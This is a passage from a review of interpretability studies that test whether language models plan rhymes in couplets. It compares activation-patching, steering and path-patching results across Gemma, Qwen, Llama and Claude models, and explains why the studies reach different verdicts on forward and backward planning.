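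To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui made five pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first line ends in "fright" or "fear", and the second line begins with "and hoped that" in both prompts. They saved a hidden state from the "fear" run, put it in the same place in the "fright" run, and had the model finish the line 20 times. A patch succeeded if the line ended on a rhyme for "fear". One patched line read "and hoped that someone would appear".

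The table shows how often this happened in some of the models when the researchers patched all layers at one position.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the eight models left out of the table, patching the line break succeeded no more than 7% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B, probes could decode the rhyme at the line break, but patching there had almost no effect. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the line break was a causally active planning site in Ma and Rui's sense.

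Patching one layer at a time shows when the information moves. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers and much less well from about layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break became effective at about the same point and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme. In the other two large models, the last word remained the effective position at every layer.

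Successful patches of the last word again often came from very low layers. The examples Ma and Rui print include patches at layers 0, 1 and 2. Replacing the state for "dark" with the state for "night" at these layers is almost the same as editing the prompt, so such patches don't show whether the model chooses its rhyme in advance.

The 63% comes from only five prompt pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and intervals calculated from so few pairs tend to be too narrow. The finding is more certain than the exact figure. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors based on ten rhymes, with 100 training lines for each. Between layers 30 and 40, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break works in this model.

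However, Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked all attention from later positions to either the line break or the last word. Rhyming broke down only when they blocked both. The model evidently has two sources for the rhyme, and when a patch makes them conflict, it usually follows the line break. Regeneration scores were highest when both sources were available, so each probably contributes to the words that lead up to the rhyme.

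### Five heads that move the rhyme

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry rhyme information to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word, and patched the top few together. The top three heads give that word at least 95% of their attention, yet patching all three produced almost no new rhymes. Patching the top five raised the rate of new rhymes to 46%.

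The natural reference is the 63% from replacing the entire state at layer 33. Measured against it, the five heads account for

$$\frac{46}{63} \approx 73\%$$

of the effect. A stricter method, path patching, isolates the route from the last word through these heads to the line break. It has two stages:

1. Run the original prompt with only the state at the last word replaced, and save what each head then adds at the line break.
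2. Run the original prompt again, unchanged except that the saved outputs replace those of the chosen heads at the line break.

In the second run, the last word kept its original state, so the new rhyme could enter only through the chosen heads. The five heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the reference rate. Random sets of heads never produced it, and neither did MLPs at the line break.

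The difference between 46% and 57% may not mean much. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the last word, so both methods should give the heads nearly the same outputs. Five pairs are also too few to establish a difference of 11 points. Adding more heads did not raise the rate, which fell to 32% under path patching with 15 heads. The evidence supports a role for a small group of heads in layers 28 and 30, but their exact share of the effect is uncertain.

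The five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break, while the two in Gemma-2-9B copy it from the end of the first line to words in the second. Together, these findings suggest that the rhyme is carried forward in two stages, but no study has traced both in the same model.

### The same position in smaller models

*Planning or Improvisation?* gives a more precise negative result for one small model, Gemma 2 2B. It used seven pairs of four-line verses that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and patched the model's state at the line break after that word at every layer. Of 1,260 new fourth lines, 11 ended on the other rhyme, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was sensitive enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The states at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some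 information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

The study also injected transcoder features at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues had done in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting the feature for "around" made it the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends with the original rhyme for "about".

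In an initial count, 38 lines seemed to have switched to the rhyme for "around" with the injection, compared with 21 without it. But some of these lines contained "around" itself, sometimes as the last word. Among lines that did not contain the word, none switched with the injection and 17 switched without it. The features had been selected because they promote particular words, so they may be poorly suited to finding a plan. The patching experiment avoids this weakness because it uses no features.

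### Comparing the couplet studies

The table brings together the studies that changed a model's internal states while it wrote a couplet or a short rhyming verse.

| Study | Model | Position changed | Test of backward planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Whether the wording suits the new ending | Forward and backward planning in some poems |
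| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Line break | No separate test | Steering changes the ending about half the time |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Positions before the rhyme | Whether any word in between changes | Improvisation |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Each token of the prompt | None, since the rhyme is the next word | Effect only just before the rhyme |
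| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Line break | None | No plan found at the line break |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Whether the steered line favours the new rhyme more than the original line does | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word or line break | Regenerating the last word without the first line | Both kinds of planning in every model |
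| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word and line break | None | Active planning site at the line break in Gemma-3-27B only |

The last three verdicts are compatible because the studies set different requirements. Ma and Rui's "one model only" refers to where a model stores the rhyme. A model that reads the rhyme from the last word of the first line fails their test at the line break, however well it prepares the rest of its line. Maar and colleagues count such a model as planning if steering changes its rhyme and its lines pass the regeneration test. The two studies' results at the line break are also consistent. Both found a strong effect there in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues found one in only one other model, Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

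The disagreement about backward planning comes mostly from different baselines. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model completed either the original line or the steered one. A model that can look up the rhyme at the last moment will often produce it after either line, so any preparation in the wording hardly affects the score. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so that only the wording could supply the rhyme, and compared the result with chance. If a steered line raised the probability of its rhyme from 3% to 10% when the model saw nothing else, that would be clear evidence of backward planning in the regeneration test. The same effect might not be visible when the model can also read the rhyme directly.

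In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, the steered words may have made the original rhyme somewhat less likely. Without steering, the models returned to that rhyme almost every time after the original words, but only about 60% of the time after the steered words. Hanna and Ameisen give this difference little weight because they had selected couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, which pushes the figure for the original words towards 100%.

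Late look-up fits most of the results for open models. In Qwen-3, the features that make the model attend to the first line typically activate two to four tokens before a line ends. A model that retrieves the sound at that point can still choose a few words that lead up to the rhyme. It would respond to steering at the last word and could pass the regeneration test, but would not respond to patching at the line break. This is planning over a few words, a much weaker ability than choosing "rabbit" before the line begins.

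These studies don't explain why only some models use the line break. Size alone does not determine it, since Gemma-2-9B uses the line break and the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B do not. Jacopin had suggested that early commitment to a rhyme depends on the number of layers, but Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and Llama-3 70B has 80, both more than Gemma-3-27B, which does use the line break. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the difference either. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as two tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text in the same way as the 27B model and don't use the line break. Differences in training remain a possible explanation, but none of the studies examined them.

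It is also unclear how much backward planning the Qwen-3 models do. Maar and colleagues found some in every Qwen model they tested, although these models rhymed rather poorly, with the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B doing slightly worse than Gemma-3-1B. Hanna and Ameisen found almost none in the same family, using different prompts and a different steering method. The difference in baselines could plausibly explain the disagreement, but nobody has confirmed this, because neither group ran both tests on the same couplets.
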